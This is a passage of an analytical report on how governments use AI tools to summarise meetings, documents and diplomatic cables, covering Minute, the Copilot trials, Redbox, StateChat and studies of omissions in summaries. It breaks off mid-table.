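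Computer Weekly's *Labour puts Humphrey AI to work for council admin* reported that Minute has tools for correcting a summary. The quality of the final version therefore depends on the official who edits it and on whether they attended the meeting.

Much of this is upstream use. The government page *Building better frontline services* lists ministers' private offices as users, along with 22 councils. It also shows Keir Starmer, then prime minister, using Minute to transcribe a meeting of the Council of Nations and Regions, where the prime minister meets English mayors and the leaders of the devolved governments. That is close to direct use, and Starmer could check any summary against what he had heard.

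Early tests in central government found that Minute cut the time needed to write up a 60-minute meeting by an hour, according to *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*, which described the full analysis as forthcoming. In the council pilot, more than 400 people used the tool. Some said it halved their note-taking time, and one council estimated it took up to 90% less time to recap some kinds of meeting. Councils gave Minute an average of 8.5 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it. These results measure time and satisfaction, so they don't show whether a summary would leave out a detail like Reid's condition.

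### The government's Copilot trials

Civil servants also tried using Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarize Teams meetings. Three published evaluations cover trials that began in autumn 2024. Their findings about meeting summaries come from users' own reports.

In the largest trial, 20,000 government employees in twelve organizations had Microsoft 365 Copilot licenses for three months. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, based on a survey with 7,115 responses. Microsoft's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks*, describes the same figure as an average across all 20,000 employees.

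Users used Copilot most often in Teams, where as many as 71% of license holders were active. Senior civil servants and officials in the grade just below them reported the largest savings from better collaboration in Teams. This suggests that senior officials used Copilot themselves, although collaboration covers more than meeting summaries. The evaluation gives no accuracy figure for the summaries.

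For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade issued 1,000 licenses and analyzed 300 diaries, in which staff recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot over a week. Transcribing or summarizing a meeting was the most common use, with 234 entries, and users estimated that it saved 1.2 hours each time. The saving fell to 0.7 hours when the department counted as a loss any time spent on output that nobody used, or on tasks that people did only because they had Copilot.

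Some of the summaries therefore covered meetings that the user would not otherwise have written up. A flawed summary may well be better than none for a manager who missed the meeting, though it also adds to the manager's reading.

In 48% of the meeting entries, users said they spent less time checking the result than they would have without Copilot. They may have found little to correct or trusted the summary too much. Across all tasks, 22% of respondents had noticed false or misleading information presented as fact, and 43% had not. The diary had no equivalent question about missing information.

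Researchers at the department also watched people work. When summarizing reports, Copilot users scored 4 out of 5 for accuracy and took under 13 minutes, while non-users scored 2.5 and took more than 41 minutes. But only three people did the task with Copilot and two without it. The researchers left out meeting summaries because they could not assess them this way.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) includes the most direct question about meeting notes. The department gave Copilot to 3,549 staff, and 85% of the 1,713 who answered the survey rated the accuracy of its meeting notes as good or very good. In 19 longer interviews, users mentioned irrelevant content, wrong emphasis and overly general summaries, mostly as minor problems they could fix. They often trusted the output because they knew the material and could see that it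 matched. The 85% is therefore weak evidence of how well the notes would serve someone who had missed the meeting.

### Counting omissions and false statements

Studies that check summaries against a transcript, or a list of the transcript's contents, can count errors that users miss. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, treats missed turns as incompleteness, and swapped speakers and changed meanings as hallucination, the usual term for false statements by a language model. In the hospital example, Marsh's missing objection is incompleteness, and crediting Lin's words to Okafor is hallucination. The omission of Reid's condition is harder to classify, because leaving it out of "Finance agreed to the date" also changes the meaning.

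Zhong and colleagues scored the two kinds of error separately on 114 meetings: 34 city council meetings, 22 internal company meetings and 58 White House press briefings. For each meeting, two language models each drafted a list of points and decisions, and further automated steps merged the drafts into a reference list. Three OpenAI models then summarized the meetings, and two language models judged the summaries.

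| Model | Listed items missed | Detail kept in the items covered | Claims judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 19.6% | 81.4% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.5% | 84.3% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.8% | 88.6% | 55.3% |

Omissions depended heavily on the model. Of the roughly 36 items on a company meeting's list, GPT-5.1 missed one or two on average and GPT-4.1 mini missed about six. Assistants that run on models released since then may miss fewer.

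The judges compared each claim with the reference list, so a true detail that was not on the list could count as inaccurate. The accuracy figures therefore do not mean that more than 40% of the claims were false. Such details probably explain part of the low score for the White House briefings, where the summaries made about 1.4 claims per listed item and accuracy was below 50%. Summaries of council and company meetings made about one claim per item, and their accuracy was around 70%.

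The miss rates may be too low, because language models also produced the reference lists. People reviewed the lists for the 22 company meetings, but for the other meetings, a point missing from both models' drafts would usually not be counted as a miss. The two drafts also differed a good deal. For the average council meeting, about 16 items appeared in both drafts and 13.5 in only one, and the later review kept nearly all of the single-draft items it examined.

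A summary can also get credit for an item while omitting a condition. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a committee approves an extension through June 2026. If the summary reports the approval without the date, the item still counts as covered, and only the score for detail drops. Reid's agreement would count as covered in the same way.

Other tests are looser. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes a competition for systems that write minutes. One criterion was whether the minutes captured the major topics, which they could do while leaving out every objection. GPT-4 did the main scoring, and the organizers told it to reconsider whether its lowest score could reasonably be higher, a step that could raise scores but not lower them.

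Comparisons with human writers are more favorable to the models. In *Afrispeech-Dialog*, medical experts rated summaries without knowing who wrote them. They rated those by leading models above those by human experts and found that the models' summaries kept more of the key facts. The human summaries ranked in the top three on only one of six criteria, accurate recall of the diagnosis. The diagnosis may well be the fact a doctor needs most, so a count of retained facts may understate how useful the human summaries were.

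### When the summary becomes the record

People use an informal summary as a reminder and can dispute it later, but approved minutes have more authority. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, minutes of a directors' meeting signed by the chair are evidence of what took place, and the company must keep them for at least ten years.

Attendees can correct the draft before it is approved. This works well for false statements, since Okafor may object to having "confirmed" anything. Omissions are harder to catch, particularly if several weeks have passed and everyone is reading the same four lines. Someone who notices that their objection is missing may also decide that it isn't worth reopening a settled matter.

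The chief executive, who missed the meeting, has less information, and nothing in the hospital summary gives a reason to call Lin. If the chief executive then tells the board that operations has tried the system and finance is content, the directors will treat both statements as settled. They will also trust the chief executive more than they would trust an automatic summary. March and Simon described the same process with human reports.

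A template with a heading for conditions and disagreements would help, because it would prompt the model to look for them. It could also lead the model to report a mild remark as a dispute, and it could not recover Lin's figure, which is missing from the transcript.

BoardEffect, which sells software for boards, lets administrators turn an approved set of minutes into a style prompt, an instruction that its AI assistant follows in later drafts. This reduces editing and keeps the minutes consistent. But if the approved set covered disagreement only briefly, later drafts may do the same, even if no director asked for that.

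### Keeping or deleting the transcript

The transcript is the easiest place to look for what a summary left out, so deleting it removes most of the chance to check, though there are good reasons to delete it.

Company secretaries have long distinguished minutes from the notes used to write them. Their professional body, the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, defines minutes as an "accurate, impartial, and balanced internal record" of the business done, in a passage quoted by Board Intelligence, a vendor of board software. A transcript fits that description poorly because it gives trivial remarks as much space as decisions. Similarly, the US National Archives' General Records Schedule 5.2 lets federal agencies destroy recordings they made in order to write detailed minutes, once the minutes exist and the agency no longer needs the recording.

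The strongest argument for deleting transcripts is probably candor. Lin might say nothing about lost bookings if the words could turn up in a lawsuit or a newspaper three years later, and then neither the transcript nor the summary would contain the warning. Transcripts also contain errors. A court that read the hospital transcript would find Okafor apparently vouching for the trial. A store of everything ministers or directors have said to one another is also a valuable target for a spy or a thief.

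The argument against deletion is that omissions often come to light late. Suppose the hospital group approves its minutes in February and deletes the transcript the next day. When staff shortages disrupt the clinics in March, Marsh has no record of having objected, which benefits the managers who chose the date. Deletion also deprives historians of evidence. In 2006 the UK's National Archives began to release notebooks in which cabinet secretaries had recorded who said what in Cabinet from 1942 onward, including much that the official minutes left out.

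An organization that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant material, whatever its normal schedule. Otherwise, a setting in the tool often determines how long transcripts are kept. Minute's retention period is configurable, with special provisions for different departments' policies, so two ministries could use the same tool and keep their transcripts for different lengths of time. A ministry that prefers to delete early can still estimate its miss rate if someone who did not write the summaries compares a sample of them with the transcripts before the deletion date.

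## Briefing tools in the British government

The Incubator for AI, which built Minute, also built Redbox, a tool that summarized policy documents and drafted briefings for civil servants from 2024 until its retirement in December 2025. It was named after the red box that carries a minister's evening papers home. Most of the documented use is by officials preparing papers for ministers.

### From Redbox to DBT Assist

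Oliver Dowden, deputy prime minister under Rishi Sunak, presented the idea as a reference system for government speeches, parliamentary records and official information. He promised that the government would use its AI tools for "routine" work and not for sensitive political tasks, according to TechRadar's *UK government set to trial AI services to replace civil servants*. A team from several departments built an early version called Redbox Copilot, which was unrelated to Microsoft's product. NHS England's *Redbox Copilot* says its staff's main contribution was getting the answers to cite their sources correctly.

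The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) lent a member of staff to 10 Downing Street for the project. According to *Generative AI in government* (Laing and Coyne, 2024), DBT wanted specialized summaries of "documents the length of a bookshelf", as accurate as a civil servant's and faster to produce. It planned to check accuracy and speed with a small group of invited users.

By February 2025, about 2,000 people in the Cabinet Office, No 10 and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) used Redbox, and about 150 more joined each week, according to DSIT's official transparency record, *Redbox*. The tool processed 7,000 documents that month, or three and a half per user. Some people only chatted with it and never uploaded anything, which DSIT listed as a risk because they might expect answers as reliable as a search engine's.

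Redbox had more than 6,000 users in total, who sent 1.3 million messages in 150,000 chats, or about 25 chats per user, according to *Building better government*, the Incubator's page about its projects. The Incubator announced the closure in October 2025 in a post listed on its *Insights* page, citing the spread of Copilot and Gemini through government. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, later wrote to a parliamentary committee that the Incubator's internal pilots had improved efficiency but that newer, widely available platforms had overtaken several of them. Global Government Forum reported the letter in May 2026 in *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*.

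DBT, meanwhile, took the Incubator's published code in 2024, had a copy running within a month, and developed it separately for about 200 trial users. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, February 2026) explains that DBT renamed its version because users kept expecting the central government product. DBT Assist replaces the blank chat box with tools for particular jobs. One of them, Submissions Checker, criticizes draft papers before officials send them to ministers. A policy adviser called it "an independent pair of eyes" and said it prevented papers from coming back for correction.

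The government reorganized both departments in 2026. DBT became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, though DBT Assist has kept its name for now, according to Apolitical's *DBT Assist*. DSIT was still being split up in August, and Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* reported that staff did not yet have confirmation of where their teams would go.

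### Parlex and the parliamentary record

Hansard, the official record of Parliament, grows by about 500 pages a day. Parlex searches parliamentary debates, written questions and committee hearings so officials can find out what members have said about a subject before briefing a minister. The Cabinet Office and No 10 got it in November 2025, and it later had more than 700 active users. It ran on OpenAI's GPT models, according to News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*, a copy of a June 2025 news report.

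Murray's letter listed Parlex among the pilots that DSIT had closed. However, a July 2026 copy of the Incubator's page marks Redbox as retired but describes Parlex as if it were still running. The page may be out of date, or the software may have stayed in use after the pilot ended. The Incubator has also published code that lets other language models search Hansard, so officials could do much the same thing through a different assistant.

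A minister about to defend a new safety rule for electric bicycle batteries might ask who will object. Parlex might find a member who once complained about "red tape for bike shops", if the model connects that phrase with the rule, but it can't find one who has objected only in private. An official who suspects that Parlex has missed a member can look up that member's speeches in minutes, because Hansard is public and sorted by speaker. Most other sources behind a briefing are harder to check.

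### A submission from source documents to minister

A submission is a paper in which officials set out a question for a minister and recommend a decision. Suppose that in early 2025 an official has to write one about the battery rule from nine documents, including an economist's estimate of the costs, a summary of consultation responses and a letter from a fire service. The table shows who made each choice in the two versions of Redbox, according to DSIT's record and DBT's equivalent, *Redbox*.

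| Choice | Redbox in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and No 10 | Redbox in DBT |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The official | The official, though the software could also draw on GOV.UK and Wikipedia |
| Model | The official, from versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini | The development team, which used Claude 3 Sonnet for every answer |
| Prompt | The official, with as few added instructions as possible | The official, after which the software classified the request and chose a way of handling it |
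| Check of the answer | The official | The official |

The official's choice of documents limits every later step. Both versions of Redbox accepted material up to Official-Sensitive, so the official would have to leave out a Secret assessment of where the batteries come from. The central version also barred personal information, which might exclude a statement from someone injured in a fire. Redbox then converted each file to plain text. It ignored images and could lose tables and footnotes, so it might keep the economist's figure but drop the note explaining that the figure left out small importers.

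In the central version, the amount of text an official could include depended on which model they chose. GPT-4o could take in 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words, and Gemini could take in a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. An official with a large amount of evidence had good reason to choose Gemini, but the record doesn't mention any advice on which model to use.

DBT's software cut documents into passages and turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It also turned the official's request into a list, then compared it with each passage's list using cosine similarity. This measure treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. DBT set the cutoff for passing a passage to the model at 0.65. With lists of only two numbers, a request of (1, 0) and a passage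 of (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the passage would reach the model. A passage of (0.6, 0.8) would be left out because its similarity is 0.6.

DBT chose what it called a high threshold so that the software would retrieve only relevant material, but a high threshold also excludes more of the useful passages. Similarity to the request is only a rough guide to importance. If the official asks about the rule's effect on manufacturers, a paragraph about blocked stairwells in the fire service's letter may well score below 0.65, even though it gives the strongest reason for having the rule. The official would see an answer that cites the retrieved passages, with no list of the ones the software excluded.

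The official then edits the answer into a draft, a senior official normally clears it, and a private secretary decides when it goes into the box. Both transparency records make the user responsible for checking the software's output, and neither gives later readers a role in checking it. Dennen and Chernbumroong write that when an official uses an AI summary in a submission, "their name is on it". They also want clear labels on AI-generated content, but they mean labels on the tool's own screen, which are lost once the official pastes the text into a document.

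So the senior official and the minister may not know which paragraphs to doubt. The Ministry of Defence similarly leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information and does not centrally track AI use in policy documents, according to Thomas's *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (2026).

### Gaps in the transparency records

Both records follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which British public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. They are more informative than anything Microsoft or Google has published about email triage. They list the models, suppliers and main risks, and link to the program's code, where a programmer could look for the instructions the software added to a user's prompt.

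The departments' documents contain very little about the quality of the output. Under "model performance", DSIT wrote that Redbox existed "to provide access to models, not to evaluate, improve or rank them". It added that the tool had passed the Incubator's testing, but gave no results. DBT cited Anthropic's scores for Claude 3 Sonnet, such as 79% on a general reasoning test and 92.3% on school mathematics. Neither test measures how often the model would leave a condition out of its summary of a long trade paper.

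The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) let users report an answer as incomplete, which is rare, but the record doesn't include the number of reports. DBT left the field on the completeness of its data blank.

The forms also go out of date quickly. DBT's form was published on October 16, 2025, with user numbers from February and a trial due to end in March. A week later, the Incubator announced it was closing the original Redbox. Most of the model versions named in the two records are now more than two years old, and switching models can change what a summary emphasizes.

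The two records don't show how many submissions contained text from Redbox, or whether anyone told the ministers who received them.

### The test with ten transcripts

In July 2024, Global Government Forum, a publisher for civil servants, tried Redbox on ten anonymized transcripts of its interviews about AI in government. Its researchers had already analyzed the interviews without AI, so they knew what a good summary should contain. They wrote the prompts, and a member of the Incubator's staff entered them during a video call. Global Government Forum's *Digital Leaders Study 2024* (2024) reproduces many of Redbox's answers.

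The researchers first asked Redbox for an executive summary of the transcripts. Judging by the sources it listed, Redbox used only six of the ten. The researchers still found that the summary matched much of their own analysis, probably because the interviewees had raised many of the same problems. A minister reading it would have got a fair account of the common views. But if the six were in effect a random selection, a warning that only one interviewee gave would have had a four in ten chance of being in a transcript Redbox didn't use.

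The researchers next asked about seven aspects of reform that the government uses to assess its programs. Redbox responded that the interviewees had not explicitly discussed leadership, collaboration or people, although the researchers had asked about each of these in almost every interview. It also failed to find one interviewee's frustrations until the researchers rephrased the question. When they asked for quotations, it returned "I don't know the answer," which they took to mean that its answer had fallen below a confidence threshold set by the Incubator.

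The mistaken answers about leadership and collaboration are false statements, but they can take as much work to check as an omission, because confirming "not explicitly discussed" means reading everything. Several of Redbox's answers referred to "excerpts" or "extracts", which suggests how the errors arose. The model could have correctly described the passages it received and still have been wrong about the interviews.

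In a later prompt, the researchers asked for findings and recommendations for a DSIT minister in no more than 500 words. They judged the result fairly coherent and useful as a starting point. But it cited the cost of satellite launches as evidence of budget concerns, although an interviewee had mentioned satellites only in passing. A minister could reasonably have concluded that satellites were a theme of the interviews.

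The researchers were "highly impressed" overall. Their test covered only one set of documents and an early version of Redbox, which the Incubator told them it had since improved.

### Comparing briefs and consultation summaries with human work

*Sci2Pol* (2025) compares experts' policy briefs with language models' briefs on the same scientific papers. It tests 13 models on 18 tasks, which range from completing a passage to writing a full brief and verifying its claims. The researchers found that the usual automatic scores, which measure how closely a text resembles a reference text, did not capture the quality of a brief. They used a language model as the judge instead and designed its scoring to agree with experts.

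They then trained three smaller models on 639 further pairs of papers and briefs. The best of these, a version of Google's Gemma, scored higher than GPT-4o, one of the models in Redbox. A department could train a model on its past submissions in the same way, and the model would probably learn what the department tends to emphasize as well as its style. But condensing one paper is easier than writing a submission, where the official has to weigh an economist's estimate against a fire service's letter.

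The Incubator has published more direct evidence about Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes. Officials often rely on such themes when they tell a minister what the public thinks. DSIT kept developing Consult when it closed Redbox and Parlex. In a 2025 evaluation for the Department for Work and Pensions, 125 reviewers assessed more than 85,000 responses and left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of them. In another evaluation, for a commission on the water industry, the figure was 64% to 69%.

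These reviewers were responding to Consult's suggestions, and those in the first evaluation spent only 19 seconds on each response, so some may have accepted themes they would not have chosen themselves. An evaluation with the Scottish government is stronger evidence, because experts also reviewed each of more than 2,000 responses by hand. Consult made little difference to the overall ranking of themes. This is useful to a minister who wants to know the most common complaints, but a serious point that three people raised could disappear without affecting the ranking. When DSIT tried Consult on 800 responses to its own call for evidence, the staff who wrote the full report still had to read them all.

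Redbox's users spoke warmly of it. One told DBT (2024) that its summaries offered "perspectives that might have been skewed or not picked up on". People do also miss things when they read alone, as this user suggests, but nobody compared the user's summaries with the documents.

### Requests for the prompts

The best evidence of a British minister directly using an assistant comes from Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts. In February 2025, New Scientist used the Freedom of Information Act to request the prompts that Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, had entered for work. DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) records that the department released them a month later. According to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*, he had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, the kind of question a minister would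 once have put to an official. He had also asked what "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant, and which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience.

Three days after the release, someone asked for the prompts and answers of four of the department's other ministers. DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held the information but refused the request under section 14 of the Act, which covers vexatious requests. A request can be vexatious because of the work it would cause, whatever the requester's motives. DSIT argued that there was a great deal of material, that several exemptions would apply to parts of it, and that staff could not easily separate those parts.

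DSIT's explanation does not quite match the request. It refers to material unrelated to Kyle's ChatGPT history, and its example of how to narrow the request is an email with a particular subject line. The requester had mentioned neither. DSIT also suggested naming specific ministers, which the requester had already done. The department may have reused text from another refusal. It also relied on section 14 to refuse a separate request for staff emails and chat messages that linked to New Scientist's article about Kyle.

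New Scientist also asked for prompts that civil servants had entered into Redbox. Departments replied that they did not retain them, according to *UK Government use of AI* (2025), a note on the story by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. DSIT's transparency record, however, states that Redbox stored data for 30 days and that even administrators could not see it. It also states that developers reviewed users' ratings each month and checked the quality of the answers, which is hard to reconcile with even administrators having no access.

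DBT kept a copy of every interaction with its own version, and staff with a valid reason could ask for access. The two systems came from the same code, so the difference reflects a choice about storage. A request about policy can easily come too late under a 30-day limit, because outsiders tend to hear of a decision months after officials drafted the advice.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has since said in its guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, that the Freedom of Information Act covers both the text that staff generate with AI for their work and the prompts they use. The right to request information still extends only to what a department holds, but if a tool keeps past conversations, the public body has to search it when a request covers them. The ICO also tells public bodies to move official information out of AI tools and into their ordinary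 records, with suitable retention periods. mySociety discussed the guidance in July in *New ICO guidance* (2026).

### Disclosure and confidential advice

Jon Baines, a data protection specialist at Mishcon de Reya, was surprised that the government could not retrieve the prompts. He accepted that the courts have not required public bodies to keep every record until it reaches an archive, but argued that records can be very important when officials may have used them to develop policy.

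Prompts are useful evidence because they show what an official asked for. "Summarize these nine documents" and "summarize the case for the minister's preferred option" could produce equally polished pages, and the minister would not be able to tell which prompt was used. A log of prompts would also show whether the official followed up on an incomplete answer.

The argument for keeping prompts confidential, as with meeting transcripts, is that it lets officials be candid. An official preparing the battery submission ought to ask an assistant for the strongest objections to the minister's plan, but might not if a newspaper could print the prompt the following month. The Freedom of Information Act partly addresses this concern by letting departments withhold information about how policy is formulated when the public interest in withholding it is strong enough.

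The need for candor is a good reason not to publish prompts while a decision is open, but a much weaker reason to delete them, since a department can keep a log closed for years and still let an auditor compare a sample of submissions with their sources. DSIT based its refusal to release the four ministers' logs on the work of sorting the material, not on candor. A department could reduce that work by filing policy chats separately from the start.

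Without logs of AI use, the public depends on official statements and accidental disclosures. In April 2026 a DSIT minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that officials used tools such as Copilot across their work and that ministers had not used AI to draft legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both statements could be true even if every briefing a minister received began as a Copilot draft.

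In November, Downing Street confirmed that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a speech before Andy Burnham, the prime minister, delivered it. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026) reported that the confirmation came after the Mail on Sunday published photographs. The government said nobody had used the suggestions, but outsiders can't check this without the chat and the drafts.

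### Proposals for how officials should use the tools

*Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, an early 2025 paper from the Institute for Government, a think tank, anticipated that ministers would start putting questions to tools like Redbox themselves. According to the paper, this could help, because better-informed ministers can challenge officials more effectively. But a minister could also become attached to a superficial point from a chatbot, and private offices would find it harder to decide what the minister should read first, because the minister could bypass these gatekeepers.

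According to the paper, the main risk in drafting is that a model can favor some political principles over others without making this clear. In the battery case, a draft might treat low prices as the goal and fire safety as a cost. If the official doesn't notice, the recommendation may contradict what the minister believes, and the minister won't know there was a trade-off to decide.

The institute therefore proposed that officials treat a model's output as a first draft from a colleague. They would correct its errors and biases, draw out the trade-offs, and check that it reflects the elected government's values. They would also add what the model lacks because nobody has written it down, such as how hospital staff get around an existing target. This last task is the most likely to correct an omission, since an official who has visited a bicycle workshop may know about a danger that none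 of the nine documents mentions.

Officials have usually built up this kind of knowledge by gathering and condensing evidence, which the tools now do. The institute suggested reserving some of that work for junior staff at first, while departments test alternatives such as apprenticeships with senior officials or periods in frontline services. This would give up some of the time the software could save. But junior staff who rarely read the sources in full will find it hard to notice what is missing from a submission when they are the senior officials clearing it in ten years' time.

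## Diplomatic cables and intelligence reports in the United States

The US State Department launched StateChat, a chatbot for its own staff, in 2024. It has more than 62,000 users, about ten times as many as Redbox had. In most of its known uses, staff apply it to material that may later reach an ambassador, an assistant secretary or the secretary of state. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has disclosed much less, but it plans to build assistants for analysts whose work can reach the president.

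### StateChat and the cable traffic

Embassies and Washington communicate formally by cable, a written report or instruction sent to a list of addressees. *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, a page by the Technology Modernization Fund, reports that department staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023. The federal fund put $18.2 million into the project. Reading one day's cables at a minute each would take 105 hours. The 6,300 figure covers all the cables the department wrote, and it is unclear what share passes through StateChat.

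The original aim was to let State Department staff "rapidly filter insights" from the department's data, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *US State Department cable says agency using AI* reported that by June 2025 staff were using StateChat to transcribe notes, draft emails and analyze cables.

StateChat handles sensitive information but nothing classified, as Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026) notes. Embassies tend to put their most candid reporting in classified cables. Suppose a desk officer, the official in Washington who follows a particular country, asks StateChat to summarize a month's reporting from one embassy. Forty unclassified cables describe orderly preparations for an election, and three classified ones report that the army's commander has been meeting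 the opposition. Even if StateChat summarizes the forty perfectly, the assistant secretary who reads the resulting memo will get the wrong idea unless the desk officer adds the other three by hand. Everyone in the department knows the rule that creates this gap, so a careful reader can ask about it.

Software also influences who receives a cable. The State Department's *AI Inventory* (2024) lists models inside SMART, the department's cable system, that pick out names and topics and rate a cable's tone. They also use past cables to recommend addressees and passlines, which are requests to pass the cable on to a particular office or person. The inventory doesn't identify the models, which may well be simpler than a language model.

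Such recommendations should save time and include addressees whom a tired drafter would forget. They will probably do worse when a subject matters to an office for the first time. If a consulate reports that a militia has started taxing cattle traders, recommendations based on earlier cables about livestock will include agriculture officials, but the counterterrorism office may be left off the list unless the drafter thinks to add it.

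### Who uses StateChat

Smith (2026), in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*, reports that StateChat grew from 150 early testers to 8,000 users over a five-month trial, and then from 12,000 to 23,000 in the first quarter after launch. The total reached about 40,000 in June 2025 and passed 62,000 a year later, in a workforce of about 80,000. Staff at 98% of American diplomatic posts use StateChat, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* (2026).

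With more than three-quarters of the workforce on the system, some ambassadors and assistant secretaries almost certainly use StateChat themselves. But Smith and the fund don't break down their totals by rank, so it's unclear whether an ambassador asks StateChat directly about the week's cables or reads a memo that a junior officer prepared with it. The largest British Copilot trial did report some results separately for senior civil servants.

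The department surveyed users in August and September 2025. About 3,700 people started the survey, and 2,706 gave enough answers to analyze. Among regular users, 90% reported saving time, and the average saving was 1.6 hours a week per task. Participation was voluntary, so people who liked StateChat may have been more likely to answer, and the department warned against drawing statistical inferences from the results. Regular users who saved no time blamed the quality of StateChat's answers, its weak links to their other systems and the time they spent verifying what it told them. The last complaint is fairly reassuring for principals, because it means that some staff check the answers.

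The fund's figures are hard to reconcile. It says users save an average of two hours a week, which would total about 124,000 hours across all 62,000 users. It also says the most common uses save 20,000 hours a week, or about 20 minutes per user. Most likely, many of the 62,000 seldom open StateChat, and the two-hour average describes frequent users.

Diplomats can also use assistants other than StateChat. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) recommends Google's Gemini, which the department has through Google Workspace, and describes AI reducing several days of analytical work to an afternoon. Two desk officers could therefore summarize the same reporting with different companies' models, and the assistant secretary who received both memos would have no way to tell that the models were different.

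### The switch from Claude to GPT-4.1

On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had declined to ease its restrictions on using its tools for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The State Department's StateChat ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the time. Nextgov/FCW, which obtained an internal document about the change, reported in *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* that the department moved it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within days. Staff who had set up customized assistants on Claude had until March 6 to switch to another approved model.

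A department making a routine switch between models could run both on the same few hundred old cables and compare the summaries. There was little time for that here, and the dispute that led to the switch was unrelated to how well either model summarized cables.

According to the internal document, GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024. An anonymous source told Nextgov/FCW that the Claude version's data ran to June 2025. Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* described the earlier cutoff as leaving less data available to users, at least temporarily. That wording could suggest that StateChat lost access to newer cables, but a training cutoff does not determine that access.

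A training cutoff, the date of the latest text a model learned from, limits what the model knows without help. The model can still read newer text, so a desk officer could give GPT-4.1 a cable from that morning and get a summary. In March 2026, Claude's knowledge was about nine months old and GPT-4.1's was about 22 months old, so both would have needed help with current events.

The cutoff can still affect a summary indirectly, because a model uses what it already knows to judge what is important. Ahmed al-Sharaa became president of Syria in January 2025. Before that he led an armed group and was better known as Abu Mohammad al-Julani. Suppose a long cable about aid deliveries mentions in its ninth paragraph that "al-Sharaa's office canceled Thursday's meeting". A model whose training data ran to June 2025 would have a good chance of recognizing that a head of state had called off a meeting.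 A model whose data ended in May 2024 might take him for a local official and drop the sentence. If the cable gave his title, or the desk officer supplied a list of current leaders, the difference would largely disappear.

The cutoff also doesn't measure how well a model summarizes. In the meeting tests by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller relative of StateChat's new model, missed more than three times as many items as GPT-5.1. Those tests didn't include GPT-4.1 itself or any version of Claude, so they don't show whether StateChat's summaries got worse in March. But they suggest that the choice of model can matter more than an extra year of news in its training data.

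The State Department adopted GPT-4.1 as a stopgap, telling staff in a memo that "For now, StateChat will use GPT4.1 from OpenAI" (quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic*, 2026). It is unclear which model runs StateChat today. Neither Smith's account of the playbook that the department published in July nor Nextgov/FCW's sponsored page *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* names one. The sponsored page reports that the department has trained roughly 55,000 people to use generative AI and that they still need to learn when to question its answers.

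On March 26 a federal judge paused the ban while Anthropic's lawsuit went ahead, but delayed her order for seven days so the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). In August a judge found that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech and barred it from enforcing the ban, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported. Such a ruling allows the department to use Claude again but doesn't require it to.

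### How different models score the same policy

The best evidence on what a change of model could do comes from *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a study designed to compare proposals for governing AI. It covers five dimensions that a policy might address: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. These are divided into 31 weighted items. Six commercial models scored policies from 0 to 100 on every item, using the same rubric and the same form of prompt, which imitated what a busy policy analyst might type.

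Each dimension's score is the weighted sum of its item scores. In the national security rubric, for example, export controls count for 15% and the protection of critical infrastructure for 20%. A bill that scored 80 on export controls, 40 on critical infrastructure and zero on everything else would get 0.15 × 80 + 0.20 × 40 = 20 for national security.

For comparison, the researchers built their own scoring model from 91 policies that they and outside experts considered representative. The model splits each policy into 200-word passages and measures how close each passage is in meaning to each rubric item, using cosine similarity, as the Department for Business and Trade did in its version of Redbox. The policy's score on each item comes from the closest passage.

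The commercial models usually agreed on what a policy was mainly about and disagreed about the rest. These are some of the scores for the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a law that restrains the largest technology platforms:

| Scored by | Antitrust | Industrial policy |
|---|---|---|
| Carvão and colleagues' own model | 50.31 | 39.24 |
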